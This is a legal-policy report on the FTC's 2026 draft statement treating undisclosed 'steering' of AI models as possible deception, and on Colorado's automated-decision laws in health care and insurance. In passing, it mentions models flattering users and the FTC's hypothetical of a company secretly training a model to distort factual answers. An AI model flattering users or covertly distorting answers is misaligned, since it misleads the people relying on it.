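# The FTC's 2026 draft statement on AI accuracy and state anti-discrimination rules in health care and insurance

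## The FTC draft and the state rules it touches

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement (the "draft statement") about AI companies that steer their models, which means designing or adjusting a model so that its outputs serve an aim other than the one users set or reasonably expect. The FTC argues that a company that steers without telling its users may deceive them, even if it does so to obey a state law. Several states have rules against discrimination by AI in health care and insurance, and following them can mean changing a model. For example, a company might sell hospitals a score that picks patients for extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse. If it finds that Black patients score lower than white patients who are just as sick, it might retrain the model to close the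 gap because a state rule requires that. Similarly, a data company that supplies a model for pricing life insurance might drop an input after a state-mandated test shows that the input raises prices for one racial group. Under the FTC's argument, either company may have deceived its customers unless it told them about the change. Critics deny that such corrections make a model less accurate, and say that the FTC can't override a state's rule in any case.

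Both examples are illustrations. The state law that the FTC names in the draft statement is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers automated decisions in several fields. Extending the argument to other states' rules on medical care, health coverage or life insurance is an inference. The law firm Steptoe made a similar inference in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* about banks and financial technology companies, which use AI to detect fraud and decide on applications, and which may have to satisfy federal consumer law and state AI laws at once. Insurers and companies that sell software to hospitals could face both sets of requirements too.

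### Terms from discrimination and insurance law

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A hospital score that subtracted points for a patient's race would be a clear example. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one protected group more than others, whatever the intent. Suppose the company behind the hospital score trained its model to predict the cost of each patient's care next year, without giving it anyone's race. Of two equally ill patients, one received $12,000 of care last year and the other received $7,000 because she lives far from a clinic and cannot easily take time off work. The model will tend to rank the first patient above the second. If patients in the second patient's situation are more often Black, the score burdens Black patients even though nobody at the company chose that result.

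A disparate impact is not by itself illegal. In employment law, where the Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims in 1971, an employer can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it. The worker can still win by pointing to another practice that would serve the employer as well and do less harm, which is why much of the argument in such cases is about alternatives.

Deleting race from the data seldom removes all information about race, because proxies remain. A proxy is a data point, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected trait because it correlates with it. The life insurer's model may have no field for race but still use postcodes and credit histories, which carry some information about race and may also help predict how long people live. If a regulator asks the insurer to stop using a proxy, the model's predictions may therefore become less accurate,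 by an amount that varies from one input to the next.

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover someone, and on what terms and at what price. Its purpose is to sort people by risk. Life insurers charge smokers more than non-smokers of the same age, and insurance law allows it. The traditional legal complaint against an insurer is that it treated two people of equal risk differently, which is narrower than a claim of disparate impact.

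Federal law bars most health insurers from basing a person's premium on their health, so concern about AI in health coverage is mainly about utilization review, the insurer's check on whether care is medically necessary and will be paid for. This review can happen before an operation, or during a nursing home stay when the insurer decides whether to pay for another week. An insurer that uses software to help with these decisions may approve care at different rates for different groups, even if no one at the company looked at race or sex.

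### The turn in federal policy

The FTC's main legal tool here is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. In April 2021, FTC staff applied it in the opposite direction, warning businesses in a published post that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could itself break Section 5. In one example, they cautioned that the models hospitals were using to allocate intensive-care beds and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic could widen racial gaps in care if developers relied on data that reflected existing bias.

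The FTC later acted on this view. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves, and did so more often in Black and Asian neighborhoods. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Most of the FTC's AI work concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy and Output* (2026), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, gives the example of DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and came under an FTC order in January 2025.

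On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation that includes such liability. He also told officials, including the FTC chair, to review pending cases that relied on the theory, and asked the attorney general to determine whether federal law displaces state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

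An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue under it. States can also still enforce their own laws. But a company with a biased model now faces less risk of enforcement by federal agencies than it did in 2023, so more of the pressure to test and correct that model comes from state rules.

The FTC's two positions address different problems, so they conflict less than they seem to. In 2021 its staff focused on the harm a biased model does to the people it is used to evaluate. In the draft statement, the Commission relies only on deception, meaning what the company led its users to believe. In theory, the company behind the hospital score could be at fault both for selling a biased model and for secretly correcting it. A later Commission could still bring cases over biased models without a change in the statute.

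### From executive order to draft statement

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a bill of its ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. An attempt to put the moratorium into a defense bill also failed. Trump then turned to executive power, as Moriarty (2026) recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised the previous FTC chair, Lina Khan, is a critic of the draft statement.

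Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FTC had 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when Section 5's ban on deception displaces state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". That wording assumes that such laws exist and that Section 5 can displace them, which left the FTC to supply the reasoning.

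Trump gave Colorado's 2024 AI law as his example, saying it could "force AI models to produce false results". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), traces the same contrast between accuracy and ideology to Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

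The 90-day deadline passed on 11 March 2026 without the FTC publishing anything. Some web pages nevertheless describe an FTC policy statement on AI from that month. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026) dates it to 11 March, which suggests that someone mistook the deadline for the publication date. The FTC's own record contradicts these pages, since the agency presented its text as a proposal in July, in response to Trump's December order. Moriarty also writes that the March deadline came and went.

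In the meantime, on 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement for the state's 2024 law. The new law relies mostly on notices and disclosure. The 2024 law never applied to anyone, because it was not due to take effect until 30 June. According to Moriarty, some observers assumed that the FTC and the White House had quietly dropped the idea of a statement, since the law that had provoked it was gone.

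The FTC released the draft statement on 1 July 2026 by a vote of 2 to 0, with no members from the opposing party on the Commission to dissent. Announcing the vote, the FTC (2026) said that Colorado's law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to advance "the state's ideological objectives". Colorado had already narrowed the law, but Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the FTC suggests federal law may displace even the lighter version. In *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, the Reuters reporters Rozen and Godoy (2026) wrote that AI companies could now face legal risk for training a chatbot to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups.

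The FTC published the formal text, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 FR 41638) and accepted public comments until 31 July. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), submitted on the last day with eight other organizations, urges the agency to withdraw the statement. The privacy group EPIC wrote the same day that the FTC has no authority to displace state law.

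The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the draft's premise that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate, and says that more than a decade of research contradicts it. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

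As of early December 2026, the FTC had not finalized, revised or withdrawn its draft statement. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an entry in a tracker of technology rules, lists no step after the comment period closed. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still called it "a proposed agency statement". The outlet expects the fight over state AI laws to move to Congress in January, when Democrats take control of the House. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the leading bill's two sponsors, has called for a version that would leave in place state laws that are more protective.

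### What a policy statement can do

An agency uses a policy statement to announce how it reads a law and intends to enforce it. The statement creates no new legal duty. In *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), the law firm BCLP says such statements are normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, and finds it curious that the FTC asked for public comment on one.

Adopting the draft statement would not change the duties that the company behind the hospital score has under Section 5. To act against that company, the FTC would have to bring a case about its particular conduct and show that a representation, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and that the point mattered to their decisions. A court could reject the FTC's reading of the law. Steptoe notes that the statement does not preempt any state rule by itself, and that it remains an open question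 whether courts will accept the FTC's theory. Until a court does, a company that ignores a state rule because of the draft statement risks enforcement by the state.

Such documents can still become very important. The deception test that the FTC would have to meet in a case against the hospital vendor began in a policy statement the agency issued in 1983. The FTC adopted the test in a decision the following year, and courts later used it. Many state consumer protection statutes also direct judges to consider the FTC's interpretations of Section 5, so an interpretation that isn't binding at the federal level can still affect a state lawsuit.

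Companies may also change their practices well before any judge rules. Steptoe already suggests that companies that build or use AI check whether their public claims about accuracy match what their models optimize for, and whether they have told users where another aim takes priority over accuracy.

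## How obeying a state rule could become deception

The deception test in the FTC's 1983 policy statement has three parts. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges this from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a specific group if the company was selling to one, as the law and economics research center ICLE explains in its comment on the draft. Third, the misleading point must be material, meaning likely to affect what people do or decide about the product. The FTC does not have to show that the company deceived any particular person, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes.

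In the draft statement, the FTC applies this test to AI in five steps:

1. AI companies tell people, openly or by implication, that their systems aim at the best possible output. This is the representation.
2. People therefore expect accuracy, and the FTC considers that expectation reasonable.
3. A company steers its system toward another aim and doesn't tell them. This is the omission.
4. The silence misleads people about something that matters to their choices, which makes it material.
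5. The company's reason for steering makes no difference, so obeying a state law is no excuse.

### What companies have promised

The FTC's evidence for the promise comes largely from chatbot advertisements. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the agency quotes Anthropic's description of its Claude models as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also says that a company that sells a tool for solving problems implies that the tool will try to solve them.

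*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), published by the think tank TechFreedom, gives the closest check of this reasoning against the FTC's past standards. Sayyed agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its makers designed it to pursue a goal those people wouldn't expect. But he regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary people do not take seriously. When an advertisement's implied meaning isn't clear from the ad itself, the FTC normally needs outside evidence of how people understand it, such as a survey. Sayyed says the FTC would need that evidence for each company and each claim, whereas the draft combines several companies' slogans into one promise by the whole industry.

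In some cases about omissions, the FTC may presume what consumers believe. The 1983 statement says that in other cases the FTC also needs evidence of what consumers expect. Sayyed finds little such evidence in the draft.

AI companies also publish warnings. ICLE points out that OpenAI tells users accuracy "will never reach 100%", and that Anthropic, in its terms, tells its users to confirm outputs independently before relying on them. The FTC anticipates this by saying that AI systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy". The warnings weaken the FTC's case only somewhat, because a company can admit to mistakes and still claim to be trying for the right answer. But they make it harder to conclude that an advertisement makes a firm promise without asking consumers how they understood it.

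### Where the 90% figure comes from

To show that people trust AI, the FTC says that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. A footnote cites a March 2026 Forbes column that reports a study by Anthropic. According to the column's headline, 91% of users do not fact-check AI.

For that study, Anthropic (2026) analyzed 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude on its website during one week in January 2026. A Claude model examined each conversation for 11 user habits that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use. One of these habits, checking "facts and claims that matter", appeared in 8.7% of the conversations.

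The study therefore counted conversations in which the user did no visible checking, not outputs that people accepted. Someone who asked about a drug dose and then looked it up on a pharmacy's website would fall into the 91%. So would someone who wanted help with a birthday poem, where there may be nothing to check. Anthropic cautions that users may compare an answer with what they already know without typing anything. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) adds in its comment to the FTC that the study did not measure whether people used the output.

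Other results from the same study don't fit the word "accept" well. In 85.7% of conversations, users built on or refined Claude's work rather than just taking the first response, and in 15.8% they questioned its reasoning. The sample left out very short exchanges and probably overrepresented early adopters.

The security company F-Secure (2026) asked people directly how often they check AI answers, and 70.1% said only sometimes, rarely or never. That is well below 90%, but it still supports the FTC's broader point that many people rely on AI without checking it much. Sayyed objects that this reliance does not show what people think the system is for. They might rely on a chatbot because they believe it pursues accuracy alone or because they believe it balances accuracy with safety and the law, and they could check it at the same rate in either case.

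### When balancing becomes steering

The FTC says that hallucinations, false statements that a model generates as if they were true, do not in themselves raise a problem under Section 5. In its view, they come from the limits of technology and resources, whereas steering comes from a decision to put another aim first. Arnold & Porter notes that a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often its model hallucinates.

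Sayyed considers this limit sensible and wants the FTC to expand it. Others doubt that technology and design are so easy to separate. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique of the draft, explains that developers choose when a model should guess and when it should say it is unsure. A model that guesses more often will give users more answers, but more of them will be false. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing for 21 attorneys general, warns that developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations. Leaving them in would then also be a design choice.

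The other limit is that the FTC accepts that an AI system may balance accuracy with being brief, clear and relevant, and that users will often expect this. A chatbot that leaves out a rare exception to keep its answer short is slightly less accurate, but few people would call that deception. According to ZwillGen, the FTC's test is whether the company designed the system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective".

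This test requires some idea of what a better output would have been, but many requests have no agreed answer. ZwillGen asked three leading chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, while ChatGPT added Albert Einstein and both Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Nobody could tell from these lists whether one of the companies had steered its model.

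Even where accuracy is clearly at stake, it can be hard to tell what the user wants. Models tend to flatter people and agree with them, because people like it. ZwillGen asks whether a developer that trains a model not to do this has overridden its users' wishes or prevented an inaccuracy. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw".

In another footnote, the FTC exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, along with limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed thinks these exemptions may be good policy but says they do not follow from the law of deception. If a company makes its chatbot refuse a request for undisclosed safety reasons, the company is putting another aim ahead of the user's, just as it would be if the hidden aim were racial equity. He proposes that the FTC treat all hidden aims alike and act only if it has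 evidence that users expected something specific and that what they got was materially different. This rule would be clearer for companies, but the FTC would have to gather evidence of users' expectations, which the draft mostly assumes.

### State law as a motive, and what the draft names

The FTC has good grounds for saying that a company's motive does not matter. Sayyed, who rejects much of the draft, calls this well settled. If a company has misled its customers about a product, it can't defend itself by showing it had a good reason to change the product. Even if a state rule led the company to retrain its model, the rule does not explain why the company didn't tell customers about the change.

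According to Steptoe, the FTC says a company might steer its AI's answers to avoid public criticism on politically sensitive topics, promote its own policy views, or comply with a state law. The FTC's most specific example is a company that secretly trains its model to distort answers to factual questions to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Sayyed traces the factual basis for this example to a single Fox News story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He argues that an agency that makes advertisers back up their claims should back up its own. BCLP says all the draft's examples are hypothetical except one, a conventional false-advertising case about a conversational AI tool that was supposed to replace human workers.

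The only state law the FTC names as a source of this pressure is the original 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act. The FTC describes it as imposing a broad duty to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impacts, including impacts from a customer's foreseeable use of the output. PPC Land reports that the FTC acknowledges in a footnote that Colorado "materially revised" the law but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". The FTC also quotes a fact sheet on national AI policy that accuses Colorado and California of considering laws that would "insert left-wing ideology" into AI. ICLE notes that the FTC does not analyze the relevant state laws or explain how they would make a company deceive anyone.

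The draft lists health, finance, education and personal relationships as subjects on which people have learned to trust AI. Law firms have connected the draft to decisions about people. Arnold & Porter gives employment, housing, lending and health care as settings in which a developer might change outputs to reduce its risk under state law. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog on consumer finance, says the draft raises questions for lenders that test their systems for disparate impact. Applying the argument to life insurance or utilization review goes beyond what these firms discuss.

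### The argument applied to a hospital score

Suppose the company behind the hospital score retrains its model to close the racial gap, as a state rule requires, but doesn't tell the hospitals that use it.

The FTC would first have to find a promise, and it would look for one in the company's own brochures, contracts and test reports. Slogans for Claude or Grok would not help much, because this company did not make them and its customers did not buy those products. If the company says in a brochure that its score finds the patients who most need extra care, the FTC can test that performance claim, which makes it much better evidence than a slogan about a thinking partner.

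The FTC would then have to show that the company steered the model away from what its customers wanted. The company clearly changed the model on purpose, but whether the change went against what the hospital wanted depends on why the hospital bought the model. If the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, training the model on illness instead of cost would help. If it wanted to forecast next year's spending for its budget, the same change could make the product worse. The words "accurate" and "best" don't specify which purpose counts.

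The draft's treatment of hallucinations creates a further difficulty. By analogy with hallucinations, the company could argue that the original model's low scores for some sick patients are a limitation of its data, and that leaving them alone deceives nobody. Once it corrects the error, it has made a deliberate change and may be accused of steering. But training the model on cost was also a deliberate choice. If hidden design choices are the problem, the FTC would need to explain why it counts only the later one.

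Materiality would be easier to show, because the hospital would probably want to know about a change that moved many patients up or down its list for extra care. The 1983 statement advises the FTC to look closely before it brings cases about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge. Sayyed says many chatbots fit that description. A hospital score does not fit it well, because staff cannot tell from a ranking alone whether it has picked the right patients.

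The argument is weakest on what the hospital expected. The customers are managers and clinicians, not the general public, and they may work under the same state rule as the company. Some would assume that the company had checked its score for racial gaps, and some might refuse to buy an unchecked score. To show that they expected no correction for those gaps, the FTC would need testimony, surveys or sales documents from this market. Anthropic's study of chats with Claude could not replace that evidence. The argument is also weaker because patients, the people most affected, may never have seen the company's advertising or known that the score exists.

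The strength of the FTC's case would depend heavily on what the company had said about the score. If the company had told hospitals that it made no adjustment for differences between racial groups and then made one, the FTC would have a conventional deception case. The case would be very hard to bring if the company had advertised that it tested the score for racial gaps and corrected them. The draft matters most for companies that say nothing about whether they make such adjustments.

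### The dispute over what users expect

ZwillGen objects that a model has no natural state for a developer to depart from, and calls model building "design choices (or 'steering') all the way down". The attorneys general make a similar point. Developers select the training data, train the model, and then adjust its behavior, often with human feedback. Each stage can introduce bias or reduce it, so human choices shape every output.

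The best reply is that a deception case does not need a neutral model. Discussing state law, Sayyed says liability depends on a mismatch between what a company represents and what is real, not on the design choice itself. Cars have no neutral design either, but a manufacturer can still lie about fuel economy. This reply preserves the basic theory but weakens the draft, because if liability depends on what a particular company told its customers, the FTC cannot presume that every AI company made the same promise. ZwillGen would have the agency return to its usual question of whether a company can back up its claims about its product.

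The attorneys general also argue that most people expect the products they buy to comply with the law. If so, users would already expect a developer to correct a model to meet an anti-discrimination rule. The National Consumer Law Center cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about housing, loans and employment does not discriminate.

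That poll measured support for a policy, not beliefs about how existing products work. A defender of the draft could add that people may expect a product to be lawful without knowing what the law required its maker to change. For example, a company that sells one national version of its hospital score might retrain it to satisfy Colorado, and a hospital in Texas would then be using a model changed to meet a rule its staff may never have heard of. This is a good answer for the Texas hospital, but it is much less convincing for one in Colorado, which has every reason to know the state's rules and to expect its suppliers to follow them.

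A third dispute is about whether people trust AI. The National Consumer Law Center cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 76% of Americans said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever, while 21% said they could trust it most or almost all of the time. The center also points to wide news coverage of hallucinations, including some that have embarrassed lawyers in court.

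Supporters of the draft can answer with evidence of what people do. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, collects some of it in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). About half of US adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 60% read the AI summaries that search engines show. When a summary appears, people click on its cited sources only about 1% of the time. In one experiment, participants rated text written by a language model about as trustworthy as text written by people, and clearer. These findings suggest that people who express distrust in a poll may still rely on AI in practice, though they do not prove that users believe what they read.

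People can also distrust a product's accuracy without suspecting its maker's aims. Someone may know that a bathroom scale is off by a pound or two and still feel cheated to learn that the manufacturer set it to read low. Similarly, a user who expects a chatbot to make mistakes may assume they are unintentional. The Quinnipiac figures therefore count more against the FTC's claim that people take AI answers at face value than against its claim that they would object to hidden steering.

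FDD argues that hidden influence on an AI system can be a material omission, because users who don't know about it cannot judge how far to rely on an answer. It compares this to paid endorsements, where the FTC already expects people to disclose a connection that a reader would not see. FDD's own concern is propaganda from foreign governments. It says that state-controlled media are overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts, partly because these outlets publish a lot and are free to read. It wants the FTC to make companies tell users when an answer relies on such sources.

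FDD's argument about foreign propaganda is probably the most persuasive case for the draft's main idea, since it does not depend on whether the hidden influence is left-wing or right-wing. It also goes further than the FTC does, because a company may pass on such propaganda without having decided to steer its model. FDD does not discuss state anti-discrimination laws, so its argument supports disclosure in general but leaves open whether a correction for bias would mislead users.

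## Colorado's automated decision law in health care and insurance

Colorado's AI law, the FTC's main example, covers decisions in both health care and insurance. Only the original 2024 act, SB 24-205, came close to requiring a company to change a model. Its 2026 replacement, SB 26-189, is lighter.

### The duty that Colorado dropped

SB 24-205 applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision about a person or were a substantial factor in one. It required developers, the companies that make such systems, and deployers, the organizations that use them in decisions about people, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That term included unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) calls SB 24-205 the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care on both developers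 and deployers.

Deployers also had to adopt a written risk management policy, complete an impact assessment and, in some cases, review the system's performance every year. According to Arnold & Porter, each assessment had to describe the foreseeable risks of discrimination, the system's known limitations, the data it would process, and how the deployer would monitor it after launch.

Under the 2024 act, once the company behind the hospital score knew of a racial gap, it would have needed to show that it had taken reasonable care. Retraining the model would have been an obvious way to do so, but warning hospitals not to use the score for certain purposes might also have been enough. The act therefore would have required the company to address the risk without dictating any output.

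The legislature postponed the act, which was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, and then replaced it. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* (2026) counts the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs and the impact assessments among the most controversial parts of the old act, and the new act contains none of the three. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made on or after that date.

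### Which decisions the new act covers

Colorado's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) instead of AI. ADMT is any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a prediction, ranking or score, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. This can include a scoring formula that uses no machine learning.

A general-purpose chatbot can fall outside the definition if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. The Colorado act may therefore not cover the chatbots whose advertisements the FTC quotes.

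Most of the act's duties apply only when ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means that its output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A consequential decision is one about providing something in one of seven fields, or about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for it. A decision about price or cost sharing also counts if it is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny the person's access.

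Health care and insurance are two of the seven fields. The legislature defined health care only as "health-care services". It defined insurance as including "underwriting, pricing, coverage, claims adjudication" and any other determination that materially affects access to benefits.

The hospital score fits these definitions because it ranks patients and affects who receives a service. The life insurer's pricing model also fits them. The act excludes routine scheduling, administrative routing and customer service triage, so it does not cover software that only books appointments.

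### What developers and deployers must do

A developer must give each deployer documents that describe the system's intended uses, the uses the developer knows are harmful or inappropriate, the categories of training data and the known limitations. The documents must also explain how to use and monitor the system and how a person should review its outputs. The developer may protect trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds information that the deployer needs for its own notices.

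The developer must also notify deployers of any material update, meaning one it knows or should know is likely to change the outputs in a way that matters for the intended use. It must report changes to "risk mitigation" too. Retraining a score to close a racial gap could fall under both requirements. Where this duty applies, a developer that corrected its model without disclosing the change would break Colorado law and risk a case under Section 5.

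Deployers owe their duties to the people they make decisions about. Before using the system, a deployer must clearly notify these people, which it can do by posting a prominent notice where they deal with the deployer. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. It must also tell the person how to find out which system it used, who developed that system and what kinds of personal data went into it.

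The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and can request a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overturn the decision, and may not default to the system's output. The right to correction covers facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores", which the legislature expressly excluded. Someone whose file lists a disease she never had can ask to have it corrected, but she has no right under the act to a different score.

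Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years, including version numbers and logs of changes where relevant. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a problem first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### Exemptions for hospitals, insurers and medical devices

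Most of these duties do not apply to the main uses of AI in hospitals and insurance companies. The Colorado General Assembly exempted "covered entities" and "business associates" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from the sections on documents, notices, correction, human review and records, except in decisions about employment. Covered entities include health insurers and most hospitals and doctors, and business associates are companies that handle patient data for them. A care provider gets the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado.

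Covered entities still have two smaller duties. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and can include it in the usual notice of patient rights. If a hospital uses ADMT to decide who qualifies for financial help, it must also explain the system's role and the types of information the system relied on, and tell patients how to ask for a correction or a review.

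An insurer subject to SB 21-169, Colorado's 2021 insurance statute, counts as complying with the new act "in the practice of insurance", whether or not it has obeyed the 2021 statute. Any other insurer must give the explanations required after an adverse decision. Health insurers have a second way to avoid the act's requirements, because HIPAA also covers them. A separate Colorado measure, HB 26-1139, deals with AI in coverage decisions.

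Medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees are also exempt from the same sections of the act as HIPAA entities. The table shows how all these provisions apply to some typical uses.

| Use | Duties under the 2026 act, apart from liability for discrimination |
|---|---|
| A Colorado hospital ranks patients for extra care | General notice that it uses advanced technologies |
| A Colorado hospital decides who gets discounted care | General notice, plus the disclosures on financial help |
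| A clinic in another state treats Colorado patients by video | Full deployer duties |
| An insurer under the 2021 statute prices a policy or decides a claim | None, since it counts as complying |
| A hospital or insurer screens job applicants | Full deployer duties |
| A data company sells a pricing model to a life insurer | Developer documents and update notices |
| A hospital uses an FDA-regulated device to guide treatment | None for the device itself |

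The row on the data company is an inference from the text. The company is not an insurer, and life insurers are not covered entities under HIPAA, so neither exemption seems to apply to it. The company behind the hospital score would usually be a business associate of the hospitals it serves, in which case this act does not require it to give them documents or update notices.

These exemptions are hard to reconcile with how lawmakers presented the bill. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a supporter argues that people who lose their health care or see their insurance rates "mysteriously skyrocket" because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria behind the decision. Yet under the act, someone whose life insurance premium rises will usually get no explanation. The legislature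 did give the insurance commissioner power to write new rules on consumer notices, and those rules may eventually require one.

### Who is liable when a customer discriminates

The FTC relies on section 6-1-1707, which deals with liability. A developer or deployer may be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws if its ADMT materially influenced a decision that unlawfully discriminated. The section divides responsibility according to each company's relative fault. Suppose a court finds that a hospital broke state law by relying on a biased score, and it attributes 60% of the fault to the company that built the score and 40% to the hospital. The company would normally be liable only for its 60%.

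A developer is liable only if the customer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If the company sold its score for choosing which patients nurses should call, and a hospital instead used it to decide whom to discharge early, the company would not be liable under this section for the discharges.

The act voids contract clauses that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discrimination. Software companies often ask customers for such clauses, so the ban may affect them more than the division of fault does. Companies can still buy insurance against these claims. A clause protecting a developer also remains valid for uses the developer never intended, provided it gave its customers the required documents.

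The exemptions for HIPAA entities and medical devices do not mention the liability section, so hospitals and their software suppliers appear to remain subject to it. But the exemptions do cover the section that defines "developer", "deployer" and "covered ADMT", terms on which the liability section depends, so a hospital might argue that it is not a "deployer" at all. This argument would not protect it from an ordinary discrimination claim, because the act leaves existing rights and remedies in place. Similarly, even if insurers count as complying with the act, the act provides that compliance is no defense under any other law.

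It is less clear how much new liability the section creates. *Colorado narrows its AI law* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, describes the section as clarifying that existing anti-discrimination laws govern the use of ADMT, while Arnold & Porter writes that the act "imposes liability" on developers and deployers. McDermott's reading fits the text better, because the legislature tied a developer's liability to a "violation of existing law" and created no new right to sue. Even so, courts now have a statute under which a developer may share the blame, which could make claims easier to bring against developers that never deal with patients or applicants.

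### Testing the FTC's reading

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC is concerned that the new act could make AI companies liable for discrimination caused by their customers' use of a product. The FTC thinks this puts "pressure" on developers to "alter" what their models produce.

No provision of the act requires a company to change a model's output. The sections on documents, notices and records cover what companies must disclose and keep. Correcting a person's data may change her score, but replacing a false input with a true one should make the score more accurate. Human review can change a decision without changing the model. The act does not require a company to test its model for differences between groups or to reduce any it finds.

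The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further than the FTC in its *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request*. It argues that bills like SB 26-189 would force AI companies to train their models in a particular way, add caveats to their outputs or withhold some outputs. The bill's text doesn't support this. It requires developers to document their systems' limitations for their business customers, but not in the systems' outputs.

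The FTC's claim about pressure is more plausible. A company that may have to pay for discrimination has a reason to prevent it, and changing the model is one way to do that. The company can instead tell hospitals not to use the score for decisions where the gap would do harm, which also limits its liability under the act. It can also give hospitals better instructions for human review, or keep the model unchanged and defend it as lawful.

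The pressure also depends on what Colorado's other laws forbid. The new act doesn't itself define discrimination, so a patient who sues over the hospital score must show that the company or the hospital violated some other state law. The company has a strong reason to close an unintended racial gap if that law covers disparate impact, but a much weaker one if it covers only disparate treatment. The 2024 act left less doubt because its duty of care covered unlawful differences in impact, and the FTC's argument was stronger against that version.

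If possible liability were enough to make a law suspect, federal employment law would be suspect too, because disparate impact claims give the makers of hiring software the same kind of reason to adjust their models. The FTC could answer that it objects to secret adjustments, whatever law prompts them. That is a fair answer, but it makes the complaint about the company's failure to disclose the adjustments rather than about Colorado's statute.

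Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could also argue that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, even though no state orders it. Such laws may lead developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully or apply consistently. This argument has some force for the hospital score. If the company is a business associate, it remains exposed to discrimination claims but has no duty under the Colorado act to tell hospitals when it retrains the model. The argument is weak for the data company that supplies the life insurer, because the act requires the company to notify the insurer of a material update, though it doesn't have to notify the people buying policies.

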